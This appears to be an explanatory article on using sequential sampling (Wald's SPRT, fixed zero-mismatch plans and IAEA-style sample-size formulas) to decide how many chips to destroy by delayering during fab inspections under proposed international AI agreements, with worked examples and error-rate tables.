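# Sequential sampling for destructive chip analysis in fab inspections

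## What a fab inspector samples, destroys and decides

In sequential sampling, an inspector tests items from a stock of goods, reads the results as they arrive, and stops once there is enough evidence to decide, instead of testing a number of items fixed in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known form of the method in the 1940s. It helps most when each test is expensive, as it is for computer chips. To find out what is really inside a chip, a laboratory has to strip it layer by layer and photograph each layer, which destroys the chip.

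An inspector might want destructive tests at a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, if governments agreed to limit which chips anyone may make or to require certain features in them. Several researchers have proposed fab inspections as part of international AI agreements, because the largest AI systems need thousands of specialised chips and only a few fabs can produce them. No AI treaty with fab inspections is in force, so there is no past practice to check a sampling plan against.

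### Wafers, lots and dies

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 millimetres across in modern plants. Machines print the same rectangular pattern repeatedly across it, and each rectangle is a die, which is a single chip, whether or not it has been cut from the wafer. A wafer holds a few dozen of the largest AI dies or many hundreds of small ones. The fab processes wafers in groups called lots, commonly of up to 25 wafers, and the operator declares each lot as a unit. A full lot of 25 wafers with 60 large dies each contains 1,500 dies.

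The masks, master plates that carry the pattern of each layer, determine what the machines print. The same machines can make a phone processor with one set of masks and an AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, with another. So an operator could declare a lot as phone processors, run it with the accelerator's masks, and send the dies to a data centre that no inspector knows about. The operator could also cheat more subtly. If an agreement required every AI chip to contain a circuit that logs the chip's work, the operator could make the declared chip with that circuit disconnected or with a hidden way to bypass it.

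How much of this shows from outside? Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give two answers that seem to pull apart. They call it difficult to discern a chip's function from its outward characteristics, and they also call AI chips easy to tell from smartphone chips, by their large high-bandwidth memory and their matrix-multiply components. Both can be true, at different stages. The memory joins the logic die only in packaging, after the wafer is finished, so an inspector looking at bare wafers cannot go by it. The matrix-multiply units are on the die from the start, but they lie under layers of wiring. (A crude swap, a big accelerator for a small phone chip, might show in the size of the dies alone. Destructive analysis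 is more plausibly worth its cost against the subtler kind of cheating.)

### Opening a die

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, outlines the procedure, which borrows from methods that chip companies already use to study failures and fight intellectual-property cases. The laboratory takes off the package, if the die has one. It then delayers the die, removing one layer at a time and imaging each exposed surface under a scanning electron microscope, until it reaches the transistors. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features on the scale of nanometres. Analysts assemble the images into a map and check that it matches the layout the operator declared. They also check that the declared layout implements the declared circuit, by tracing its wires and transistors back to a list of components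 and connections. If the die is not the declared product, the laboratory reports a mismatch. Delayering destroys the layers that carried power and signals between the transistors, so the die cannot go back into stock and a second laboratory cannot repeat the test on it. Any dispute has to be settled using the images and other dies.

The declared layout needs to be checked against the declared circuit only once per product, since that check involves no physical die. Every die in the sample, however, must be imaged and compared with the declared layout. No sample size will catch a backdoor that the operator hides in the declared design itself, because every die will match its declaration. Baker and colleagues treat the search for such backdoors as a separate task for whoever reviews the design.

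Two of their suggestions for speeding up the work affect what counts as one test. A laboratory could delayer many copies of a chip at once, each down to a different layer, and image all the layers in parallel. But a single finding would then draw on many dies and make sense only if they were all the same product, which the inspector does not know. Or the laboratory could scan only a chosen part, such as the security module, but it would miss changes elsewhere. The simplest convention for sampling is that each test uses one die and gives one result, and the running example below follows it.

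Delayering, scanning and circuit checks are not routine verification tools. Baker and colleagues describe them as technically ambitious and name oversight of the manufacturing process as a possible alternative or complement. The operator would also have to disclose the relevant part of the design, or all of it, so that the laboratory could compare its images with it.

### What proposals for AI agreements say about fabs

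*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, three of which include chip fab inspections. This literature mentions sampling chips fairly often but hardly ever includes a plan for doing it.

The most detailed account is in an appendix to an older paper, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). It imagines an agreement under which states report every cutting-edge AI chip by a unique identifier, and Baker states that it is an illustration, not a policy suggestion. To guard against under-reporting of the fab's output, Baker would put instruments on the machines, monitor the fab's purchases of materials and watch everything that leaves the site. To guard against tampering, inspectors would name a random sample of identifiers and the operator would present those chips for examination,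 including soon after production. Inspections would often come at short notice and at random times.

Baker also gives a formula for the number of chips to examine, based on how many chips a serious violation would need, how many chips there are in all, how often the examinations must recur, and the desired probability of detection. If a violation takes 100,000 chips out of 2.5 billion, a 90% chance of catching it requires about 58,000 examinations a year; if it takes only 10,000 chips, the figure is 580,000. These numbers are fixed before anyone examines a chip. Baker's cost estimate also assumes a mild test, in which examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. Delayering 58,000 dies a year would destroy them, and an inspector who had to do it would have good reason to ask whether the first few hundred results were already enough.

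Later authors say less about sample sizes. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could bound a fab's output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, and could examine a sample of chips, perhaps midway through production, to confirm that they contain the required mechanisms. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe using inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check a fab's capacity and look for unauthorised production, which they rate as highly feasible within a year. Separately, experts would evaluate chip designs and confirm that "a small number of randomly selected fabricated chips" follow them, but Scher and Thiergart do not specify the number. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026)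 suggests that, under an agreement restricting research on better AI chips, independent teardowns could show whether the performance of new chips is gradually rising.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has an article on chip production. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly, and production of AI chips would stop at any facility where monitoring proved infeasible. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex. Elsewhere, it forbids parties to destroy AI chips without oversight and requires a certificate for each destruction. If negotiators extended that rule to dies taken from a fab, the inspector would have to account for every die the laboratory destroyed.

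None of these works on fab inspection contains a sequential sampling plan. Baker's formula gives a fixed sample size. Baker and colleagues come closest to the problem because they discuss delayering, but they call for a random sample without giving its size or a stopping rule. The omission is not a serious fault in works that survey dozens of measures, but it means the sampling plan has to come from statistics rather than the treaty literature.

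### Two hypotheses, two errors

At the end of the tests, the inspector either clears the operator or raises an alarm. Statisticians treat this as a choice between two hypotheses about the mislabelled fraction, the share of dies in the inspected stock that are not what the operator declared. Under the hypothesis of honesty, the fraction is zero. The laboratory may still report occasional mismatches, but they would all be innocent mismatches, in which damage, dirt, a laboratory error or a clerical slip made a truthfully declared die look wrong. Under the hypothesis of cheating, the fraction equals the level the inspector wants to detect.

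The inspector can make two kinds of error, and a plan needs to limit the probability of each. The miss probability, β, is the chance that the inspector clears an operator whose mislabelled fraction is at the level to be caught. The false-alarm probability, α, is the chance that the inspector raises an alarm against an honest operator. An inspector could make α zero by never raising an alarm, or β zero by always raising one, but reducing both together takes more tests or more accurate ones. If innocent mismatches never happened, a single mismatch would prove cheating, and α would be zero under any sensible plan. Real laboratories do produce innocent mismatches, and the choice of plan depends heavily on how often they occur.

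In the running example, an inspector faces a large stock of dies and wants at most a 5% chance of clearing an operator who has mislabelled 10% of it (β ≤ 0.05 when the mislabelled fraction is 0.10). Laboratory errors are ignored for now. A randomly drawn die then matches its declaration with probability 0.9 even though the operator is cheating, so one clean result is very weak evidence of honesty. The probability of ten clean results in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, still far above the 5% limit.

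The choice of 10% is arguably lax. In a stock of 100,000 dies, 10% is 10,000 chips, the lower of the two figures Baker used for a serious violation. The plan also gives no guarantee for smaller fractions. If the operator has mislabelled only 2% of the stock, the chance of ten clean results in a row is about 82%. An inspector who worries about smaller diversions has to set the level lower and destroy more dies.

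The chance that a cleared operator is a cheat differs from the 5% because it also depends on how common cheating is. The inspector can control β through the plan, but not the share of operators who cheat. If 100 operators in 1,000 cheat at the 10% level and the plan raises no false alarms, the inspector clears 5 cheats and 900 honest operators, so about one cleared operator in 180 is a cheat. If half of all operators cheat, the figure is about one in 21.

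The arithmetic also depends on how the inspector draws the dies. The stock is "large" if removing a few dozen dies barely changes the mislabelled fraction among the rest, so that each draw is effectively independent. Clumping is a more serious problem. All the dies on a wafer normally come from the same masks, and an operator who cheats will probably mislabel whole wafers or lots. The inspector would then learn little more from ten dies on one wafer than from a single die. The example therefore assumes that the inspector draws each die at random from the whole stock, by identifier, and that the stock stays in place until the last draw.

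The inspector can plan the tests in four ways. In a fixed plan, the inspector chooses the number of dies before sending any to the laboratory and decides when all the results are in. In a one-at-a-time plan, the inspector weighs the evidence after each result and sends another die only if that evidence is inconclusive. Wald's sequential probability ratio test is the standard rule for this. In a batch plan, the inspector sends a round of several dies, reads their results together, and then either decides or orders another round. In a steered plan, the inspector uses the early results to choose which lots or wafers the next dies come from.

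## The case for a sample size fixed in advance

The simplest fixed plan clears the operator only if all n dies in the sample match their declaration, and a single mismatch raises an alarm. The inspector may learn a lot from the first few results and still destroy the rest. Even so, if honest dies never mismatch, no more complex rule clears an honest operator with fewer tests, apart from a rounding gain of about half a die. Most operators an inspector meets will be honest if an agreement works at all.

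### How many dies the plan needs

In the running example, the chance of missing an operator who has mislabelled 10% of a large stock must be at most 5%. The operator escapes detection only if all n sampled dies match, which has probability (1 − 0.10)^n. That probability is 5.2% with 28 dies and 4.7% with 29, so n = 29. In general, for a mislabelled fraction p and a limit β on the chance of a miss, n = ln β / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

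The size of the stock does not appear in the formula. Twenty-nine dies are enough for a stock of 100,000 or 10 million, as long as the inspector cares about a fraction of the stock rather than a number of chips.

Small stocks need slightly fewer tests, because each matching die removed raises the share of mislabelled dies in the rest. Suppose 10 of 100 dies are mislabelled. The first draw matches with probability 90/100, the second with probability 89/99, and so on. Multiplying these gives the exact miss probability (from the hypergeometric distribution). It is 5.5% after 24 matches and 4.8% after 25, so the inspector needs 25 dies. Testing them destroys a quarter of the stock, which suggests that inspectors should pool small lots into larger stocks where they can.

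### How nuclear inspectors set the number

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have long used this kind of plan. They check that states have not diverted declared nuclear material, and they cannot measure every container. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, gives the basic formula for the number of items to verify:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

N is the number of items in a stratum (a group of similar items), and D is the smallest number of falsified items that would add up to a serious diversion. For 100 dies with 10 mislabelled and β = 0.05, the formula gives 25.9, which rounds up to 26 dies, one more than the exact answer.

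The formula is easiest to understand by starting with one mislabelled die. If the inspector samples n of the N dies, that die is left out with probability 1 − n/N. If the D mislabelled dies were left out independently of one another, the sample would miss all of them with probability (1 − n/N)^D, and setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. They are not quite independent, because each mislabelled die left out of the sample takes one of the N − n places outside it and leaves fewer for the others. The true probability of missing them all is therefore a little lower than (1 − n/N)^D, and an inspector who uses the formula tests slightly more dies than necessary.

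The IAEA's older *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982), which explains the statistics, acknowledges this and offers a closer approximation, ½(1 − β^(1/D))(2N − D + 1). For the 100 dies it gives 24.7, which rounds up to the correct 25. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation never saves more than three samples in any case relevant to safeguards, but they add that the saving is appealing when samples are expensive. Dies that have to be delayered are surely expensive enough, and the exact calculation takes little computing.

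The agency starts from a goal amount of nuclear material rather than a fraction of the items. It divides that amount by the average amount in each item to get the number of items a cheat would have to falsify, on the assumption that a cheat will falsify as few items as possible, each as thoroughly as possible. In one of the manual's examples, a plant holds 12,000 containers of 20 kg of uranium each, and the goal amount is 1,500 kg. A cheat would have to falsify 75 containers, and a 5% miss probability requires checking 470. An agreement about chips could also start from an absolute number. If 10,000 chips make a serious violation, the formula gives a sample of 30 dies from a stock of 100,000 and 300 dies from a stock of a million. When the number of chips that counts as a violation is fixed, the sample size grows roughly in proportion to the stock.

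A cheat may spread the violation over several strata so that each contains too little to notice. To guard against this, the manual sizes the sample in each stratum as though the whole goal amount were missing from it. If the cheat then takes only a share of the goal amount from a stratum, the miss probability there is β raised to the power of that share. The shares add up to one, so the miss probabilities multiply to β however the cheat divides the violation. The manual works through three ways of splitting 1,500 kg of uranium over seven strata and gets overall miss probabilities of 4.4%, 4.9% and 4.3%, which differ slightly from 5% because of rounding up. A fab inspector could get the same protection by treating each declared product as a stratum, but it requires a lot of sampling. The seven samples in the manual's example total 994 items.

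This precedent needs care for two reasons. First, the tests are much milder. The IAEA manual lists tipping a container, to feel whether it is close to its recorded weight, as a possible test, and this doesn't destroy the container. Second, the agency often accepts less certainty than the running example requires. The IAEA glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common detection probabilities. For 100 dies with 10 mislabelled, the formula gives 3, 7 and 21 tests respectively. Low detection probabilities are more defensible when inspections recur, since an operator who cheated afresh before each of four inspections at the 50% level would have about a 6% chance of escaping all four. The glossary also notes that the achieved probability is lower if the measurement sometimes fails to recognise a defect. In the large-stock example, if the laboratory recognised only nine in ten mislabelled dies, the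 inspector would need 32 tests instead of 29.

The space industry has a closer parallel, in which testing does destroy the item. Womack's *Computing Risk of Pyrotechnic Devices Using Lot Acceptance Testing* describes how NASA and the US military accept lots of the small explosive devices that separate rocket stages or shut fuel valves. Every device in a lot first goes through tests that leave it intact, such as X-rays and leak checks. Testers then randomly select a predefined number of devices, expose them to heat, shock and vibration, and fire them. One failure is usually enough to reject the lot.

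Engineers do use the zero-mismatch plan when testing is destructive, but their way of choosing n is a worse model for fab inspections. NASA requires testing 10% of the lot or ten devices, whichever is greater. For 100 dies with 10 mislabelled, that gives ten tests and a 33% chance of missing the cheat. For 1,500 dies with the same fraction mislabelled, it gives 150 tests, about five times as many as are needed to keep the chance of a miss to 5%. Womack's method starts from a given sample size and test severity and works out the remaining risk. A fab inspector would do better to choose the miss probability first and calculate n from it.

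### Why no rule clears an honest operator sooner

Suppose that honest dies never mismatch, and that the inspector never raises an alarm while every result so far has been a match. The inspector may follow any stopping rule, looking at the results one at a time or in batches and using any calculation to decide whether to continue, provided each die is a random draw from the whole stock.

An honest operator's record contains only matches. If the stopping rule involves no chance, the inspector always stops after the same number of these matches, m, and clears the operator. An operator who has mislabelled 10% of the stock produces the same record with probability 0.9^m and is then cleared too. To keep the probability of missing such an operator at 5% or below, m must be at least 29.

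When the operator is honest, every sampled chip will match, so the inspector cannot get an unusually convincing run of results that would justify stopping early.

The inspector could still introduce chance deliberately, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether to stop. Let T be the number of matches after which the inspector clears an honest operator, which now varies from one inspection to the next. The miss probability is then at least the average of 0.9^T. The function 0.9^n is convex: each extra die reduces the miss probability by less than the die before it did. Jensen's inequality holds that the average of a convex function is never below the function's value at the average. Writing E for an average,

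β ≥ E[0.9^T] ≥ 0.9^(E[T])

and taking logarithms gives E[T] ≥ ln β / ln 0.9, or about 28.4 when β is 0.05.

An inspector who tosses a coin to choose between testing 19 dies and 39 tests 29 on average, the same as in the fixed plan. But the miss probability is 13.5% with 19 dies and 1.6% with 39, so it averages 7.6% instead of 4.7%. Testing ten fewer dies raises the miss probability more than testing ten more lowers it. The only randomisation that helps is between 28 and 29 dies, which uses up the slack left by rounding the sample size to a whole number. It lowers the average to 28.45, and saving about half a die is not enough to justify complicating a treaty.

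The same argument applies to small stocks, because the exact miss probability is also convex. With 100 dies, 10 of them mislabelled, the lowest possible average sample size is 24.7 dies, compared with 25 for the fixed plan.

The proof does not depend on the cost of a test. Delayering may cost thousands of times more than tipping a container, and the inspector will be that much keener to stop early, but an honest operator still has to supply 29 matching dies.

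### What stopping at the first mismatch saves

If the operator is dishonest, stopping early can save some tests. Under the zero-mismatch plan, one mismatched die triggers the alarm regardless of the remaining results, so the inspector can stop there without affecting either error probability. This works only if results come back before the laboratory has destroyed the other dies.

The inspector always carries out the first test, then the second only if the first die matched, the third only if the first two did, and so on up to the 29th. If 10% of the dies are mislabelled, the average number of tests is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + … + 0.9^28, which equals (1 − 0.9^29)/0.1, or about 9.5. The inspector therefore saves about two thirds of the 29 dies on average. Larger violations end the inspection even sooner.

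| Mislabelled fraction | Chance that the operator is cleared | Average tests if the inspector stops at the first mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 29 |
| 2% | 56% | 22.2 |
| 5% | 23% | 15.5 |
| 10% | 4.7% | 9.5 |
| 25% | under 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 50% | practically zero | 2.0 |

Sequential sampling saves few tests on average unless cheating is very common. If 100 operators in 1,000 cheat at the 10% level, the average over all inspections falls from 29 tests to about 27. If ten in 1,000 cheat, it falls to 28.8, a saving of one die in every five inspections. If half of all operators cheat, the average falls to about 19, but an agreement with that much cheating probably has more serious problems than the cost of laboratory tests.

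Even this saving may disappear, because after an alarm governments will want to know whether the operator mislabelled a handful of dies or a third of the output, and a record that stops at the first mismatch is nearly useless for that. If the first die mismatches and the inspector stops, the 95% confidence interval for the mislabelled fraction runs from 2.5% to 100%. Testing all 29 dies and finding three mismatches narrows it to between 2% and 27%. That range is still wide, so an inspector who has to measure the scale of a violation may well need to test more than 29 dies, and the follow-up would then include the tests that stopping early had avoided.

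Nuclear safeguards work in roughly this way. The IAEA glossary describes a follow-up plan with its own sample size, which inspectors calculate after they find a defect. The IAEA manual defines detection as finding a single defect, then discusses possible next steps: inspecting every item in the stratum, letting the facility correct its records before another inspection, or, most likely, estimating how much the defects matter. It also gives a method for bounding the number of defects in the whole stratum. The precedent is therefore a sample size fixed in advance for operators whose items all pass, and more work if inspectors find a defect. If the proof above is right, this division is sensible, because the sampling fixed in advance is the part that nobody can shorten.

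### Budget, request and rule

The practical merits of a fixed number would count for something even if it cost a few more dies. One is that everybody knows the bill beforehand. The IAEA glossary describes both an estimate of the yearly inspection effort at each facility, which the parties write into their detailed arrangements, and a legal maximum. For reactors and sealed stores the maximum is 50 person-days a year, where a person-day is one inspector with access for up to eight hours. A fab agreement could cap the number of destroyed dies in the same spirit. Baker lists disruption and financial cost among the things that negotiators of nuclear verification were under pressure to limit, and "29 dies per inspection" is a figure that an operator can price. (Stopping at the first mismatch keeps this merit, since 29 is still the most the inspector will ever use to reach a decision.)

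With a fixed plan, the inspector also makes only one request. The IAEA manual requires inspectors to choose items by a random procedure, because a cheat would falsify whatever an inspector found awkward to reach, and people are bad at picking randomly. The inspector runs that procedure once, hands over a list of 29 identifiers, and takes those dies away together. The stock has to stay in place only until the last draw, which here can happen on the first day. The parties might still want to hold the rest of the stock until the laboratory reports, if the alarm is supposed to stop mislabelled dies from leaving the fab, but the operator does not have to keep it ready for further requests.

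Finally, the rule is short enough to negotiate. The parties have to agree on how many mislabelled dies would be serious and what chance of missing them is tolerable. Both are political questions, and the manual likewise treats the goal amount as an input from outside the statistics. The rest is arithmetic that either side can repeat on a pocket calculator. A fixed sample size also leaves the operator no grounds to complain that the inspector kept testing until something turned up. A sequential rule written down beforehand would prevent this complaint too, but the parties would have to agree on more, such as when the inspector looks at the results and how strong the evidence must be at each look.

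The weakest assumption here is that honest dies never mismatch. The IAEA manual takes the false-alarm probability of these tests to be zero, and the IAEA glossary explains that inspectors often assume a zero mistake rate to simplify the calculation. That assumption is more plausible for detecting a broken seal than for comparing nanometre-scale images with a chip layout. If 1% of honest dies came back as mismatches, the 29-die plan would raise an alarm against about one honest operator in four. The proof would also fail, because it relies on an honest record containing only matches, and the inspector would need a plan that tolerates some mismatches.

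## The case for stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

A fixed plan has to test many more dies if it must tolerate mismatches from honest operators. Suppose the laboratory reports a mismatch for 2% of truthfully declared dies, and the inspector wants to catch an operator whose dies mismatch 10% of the time. To keep the risks of accusing an honest operator and clearing a cheating one to 5% each, a fixed plan has to test 89 dies and clear any operator with four mismatches or fewer. An inspector who weighs the evidence after every result, and stops once it suffices, needs about 55 dies on average if the operator is honest and about 38 if the operator is cheating, and makes slightly fewer errors of both kinds.

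Stopping early would save honest operators nothing if tests never erred, but it benefits them when tests sometimes do, because their records then vary. Some contain two or three mismatches caused by test errors, while others are unusually clean, and an inspector can stop early on a clean one.

(A mismatch rate of 10% corresponds to a mislabelled fraction of about 8.2%, because 2% of the truthful dies in the stock mismatch as well.)

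### A question from the US Navy

Sequential sampling came out of weapons testing in the Second World War. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, a historical paper, ammunition inspectors felt justified in cutting a test short when the early results were very good or very bad, and the US Navy wanted to know when this was legitimate. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) traces the question to Captain Garret Schuyler of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, who wanted a rule, set in advance, for ending an experiment early. The question went to the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which did mathematical work for the armed forces.

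Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020) quotes at length from the 1980 memoir in which W. Allen Wallis, the group's research director, told the story. A standard test could take thousands of rounds, and the officer had remarked that someone wise and experienced would often see the answer after a few hundred. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman realised that a test that usually ended sooner might be better overall, even if it was slightly worse than the classical test when run to full length. Wallis doubted that he and Friedman knew enough mathematics to work this out, so they took the idea to Abraham Wald.

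Wald was not enthusiastic at the first meeting. The next day he phoned to say that the idea was logical but that such tests would probably be less powerful than existing ones. The day after that, he phoned again to say that the tests existed and were more powerful, and that he could tell Wallis how to make them.

Wald wrote up the theory in a restricted report in 1943. The National Defense Research Committee considered the results useful enough to keep from the enemy. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) made them public, and a book followed in 1947.

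### Weighing each result

An inspector using Wald's rule, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), updates the likelihood ratio after each result. This is the probability of all the results so far if the operator is cheating, divided by their probability if the operator is honest. The ratio starts at 1, rises when a result fits cheating better, and falls when it fits honesty better.

In the example, a die matches with probability 0.98 under honesty and 0.90 under cheating, so each match multiplies the ratio by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918. A mismatch has probability 0.02 under honesty and 0.10 under cheating, so each one multiplies the ratio by 5. After n tests with d mismatches, the ratio is

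L = 5^d × 0.918^(n − d)

About 19 matches cancel one mismatch. The order of the results does not change L, but it can affect when the inspector stops.

The inspector raises an alarm as soon as L reaches an upper limit A, clears the operator as soon as L falls to a lower limit B, and otherwise sends another die. Wald's limits are

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

With both error rates at 5%, A is 19 and B is 1/19, so the inspector stops when the results are at least 19 times as likely under one explanation as under the other.

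Anyone who has an estimate of how common cheating is can multiply the odds of cheating before the inspection by the ratio to get the odds after it. If 100 operators in 1,000 cheat, the odds before the inspection are 1 to 9. An alarm with L at exactly 19 changes them to 19 to 9, so the chance that the operator is honest is still about one in three. An alarm at these limits is therefore a reason to investigate further, and an agreement that attached serious penalties to an alarm would need a higher upper limit.

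### Why the limits bound the errors

Consider every possible record that ends in an alarm. The rule ensures that each of them is at least A times as probable under cheating as under honesty. Add up the probabilities of all these records under cheating, and the sum is the chance of catching a cheat, 1 − β. Add them up under honesty, and the sum is α. Since the inequality holds for every record, it holds for the sums:

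1 − β ≥ Aα

The same reasoning applies to the records that end with the operator cleared. Each is at most B times as probable under cheating as under honesty, so

β ≤ B(1 − α)

If L always landed exactly on a limit, both lines would be equalities, and solving them for A and B would give Wald's formulas. In practice L usually jumps a little past the limit, because results come in whole dies. Wald ignored this overshoot to obtain his approximations, as Lai (2009) explains in *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985*. The overshoot changes the error probabilities only slightly, and mostly for the better. Because 1 − β can't exceed 1, the true false-alarm probability is at most 1/A, which is 5.3% here instead of 5%. The same bound applies to the true miss probability, and their sum can't exceed the 10% the inspector aimed for.

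The argument doesn't depend on how many tests the inspector makes. Even if an inspector refused to clear anybody and kept testing dies in the hope that L would reach 19, it would do so for at most one honest operator in 19. Wojton and colleagues warn that repeated looks at the data give wrong answers if the analysis doesn't account for them. The SPRT's limits do account for them, so the complaint that an inspector can keep testing until something turns up is fair against someone who applies a fixed-sample rule after every new result, but not against an inspector who uses the SPRT.

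### One inspection, die by die

Nobody has to calculate L during an inspection. The parties can work out the stopping points beforehand and write them into a short table:

| Mismatches so far | Raise the alarm if the latest one came by test | Clear the operator at test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 35 |
| 1 | – | 55 |
| 2 | 5 | 75 |
| 3 | 25 | 95 |
| 4 | 45 | 115 |
| 5 | 64 | 135 |

Suppose the first mismatch comes at test 12. The eleven matches before it have brought L down to 0.39, and the mismatch raises it to 1.96. Eighteen more matches lower it to 0.42, and a second mismatch at test 31 takes it to 2.1. Two mismatches in 31 tests are far too few for an alarm. If no third one appears, L falls to 0.0499 at test 75, just below 1/19, and the inspector clears the operator.

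If there are no mismatches, the inspector stops after 35 dies. This is six more than in the zero-mismatch plan for a 10% mislabelled fraction, mainly because the smaller fraction in this example is harder to detect. About 49% of honest operators have no mismatch in their first 35 dies, and these short inspections account for most of the reduction in testing. For each mismatch, the inspector must test about 20 more dies before being satisfied.

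At the other extreme, two mismatches in the first five tests are enough for an alarm. This happens to an honest operator only about four times in 1,000, but governments may find it hard to accept an accusation that rests on two dies. If so, they could choose a smaller α.

### The average number of tests

The number of tests now varies from one inspection to the next, and the average for a given true mismatch rate is called the average sample number. Wald found a simple approximation for it, which is easiest to follow with logarithms. On a log scale, each match lowers the total by 0.085 and each mismatch raises it by 1.609, while the limits stand at +2.944 and −2.944. For an honest operator the total falls by an average of

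0.98 × 0.085 − 0.02 × 1.609 = 0.0513

per test. The inspection ends at the lower limit 95% of the time and at the upper limit 5% of the time, so the average total at the end is about −0.90 × 2.944, or −2.65. Dividing the distance by the speed gives 2.65/0.0513, or about 52 tests. A cheat's total rises by an average of 0.0843 per test, which gives about 31 tests. Lai calls the result behind this division Wald's equation. It is exact if one uses the true average total at the end, and the approximation comes from assuming that the total stops exactly on a limit.

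An exact count of the possible records gives true averages of 54.6 tests for an honest operator and 38.3 for a cheat, so Wald's approximation is about 5% too low in the first case and 18% too low in the second. The error is larger for cheats because a cheat's inspection usually ends with a mismatch, and one mismatch covers more than half the distance from the starting point to the upper limit, so the total often lands well beyond it. The overshoot also makes errors less likely. The true false-alarm probability is 3.0% and the true miss probability is 4.9%, compared with 3.3% and 5.0% for the fixed plan of 89 tests.

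An inspector following the fixed plan could stop before testing all 89 dies, either at the fifth mismatch, when an alarm is certain, or at the 85th match, when clearance is certain. To keep the comparison fair, the last column of this table allows for stopping early.

| True mismatch rate | Chance that the SPRT clears the operator | Average tests, SPRT (exact) | Wald's approximation | Chance that the SPRT needs more than 89 tests | Average tests, fixed plan stopped once its outcome is certain |
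|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 35 | 35 | 0% | 85 |
| 2% | 97% | 55 | 52 | 13% | 86 |
| 5% | 54% | 77 | 63 | 31% | 77 |
| 10% | 4.9% | 38 | 31 | 7% | 49 |

The SPRT saves an honest operator about 31 dies per inspection even compared with this better version of the fixed plan. If 100 operators in 1,000 cheat, the SPRT uses 53 dies per inspection on average, and the fixed plan uses 82. Stopping at the first mismatch in the 29-die plan saved much less.

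The advantage for honest operators grows as the parties demand fewer false alarms. Suppose they lower α to 0.1%, because a false accusation could wreck the agreement, and leave β at 5%. The smallest fixed plan that meets both requirements tests 167 dies and allows ten mismatches. Under the SPRT, the upper limit rises from 19 to 950, but the lower limit, where an honest inspection nearly always ends, hardly moves. An operator with no mismatches passes at test 36 instead of 35, and the average for honest operators rises only from 52 to 58 by Wald's approximation. When the operator is cheating, the average rises from 31 to about 75 by the same approximation, and no alarm is possible before the fifth mismatch. This seems a very good trade for a treaty, since the extra dies come mostly from operators who are breaking the agreement.

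### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test for deciding between two simple hypotheses can improve on the SPRT's average sample size without allowing more errors. Any other test whose two error probabilities are no larger than the SPRT's needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. This is remarkable because one might expect to have to choose between sparing honest operators and catching cheats quickly.

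The theorem, however, compares tests at the SPRT's actual error rates, which are 3.0% and 4.9% in the example, not the nominal 5%. A plan whose error rates were closer to 5% could need fewer dies. The theorem also assumes that observations are independent draws with the same cost, and it doesn't account for how long they take. An inspector who must wait weeks for each result may prefer a plan that uses more dies but finishes sooner.

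Its main limitation is that it covers only the two mismatch rates written into the test. The true rate could well be 5%, either because the operator has mislabelled about 3% of the stock or because the laboratory makes more mistakes than the parties assumed. At that rate L tends toward neither stopping limit, because matches lower it about as fast as mismatches raise it, and the inspection ends only when chance produces a long enough run one way. Wald's approximation gives an average of about 63 dies tested, but the exact average is 77, the same as for the fixed plan with early stopping. Armitage remarks in the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* that even the worst average for an SPRT is often below the size of the fixed plan with the same error rates. That holds here only if the fixed plan always tests all 89 dies.

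Neither plan gives a sensible decision at 5%, because each clears the operator about 54% of the time. If the operator is honest and the laboratory is to blame, the false-alarm probability is therefore about 46%, whatever the parties agreed. The parties have to choose the 2% figure carefully because the whole calculation depends on it.

Statisticians have also looked for tests that are more efficient when the true mismatch rate lies between the two hypothesized rates. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician Tze Leung Lai's work, covers one of them, Gary Lorden's 2-SPRT. This test adds a third rate between the other two and compares each original hypothesis with it. The inspector rejects the first original hypothesis that fits the data sufficiently worse than the third rate does. In a case like this one, the two limits converge as the tests go on, so the inspection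 has a maximum length. The 2-SPRT is slightly less efficient than the SPRT when the operator's true rate is exactly 2% or 10%. It may still be a better choice than Wald's rule for a treaty whose parties can't predict the operator's rate, though it is harder to explain.

### Capping the number of tests

Wald's rule sets no maximum number of tests. The inspection will eventually end, but the table above shows that 13% of honest inspections run past test 89, and at a true rate of 5% almost a third do. Armitage warns that this variability can be a serious drawback. It is a problem at a fab because the inspector would have to keep the stock in place and the operator would want to know the maximum possible cost.

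The usual remedy, which Wald suggested, is truncation. The parties agree on a maximum number of tests, and if the results have reached neither limit by then, the inspector makes whichever decision they better support. This increases the errors somewhat, because a few inspections end before the evidence is strong enough.

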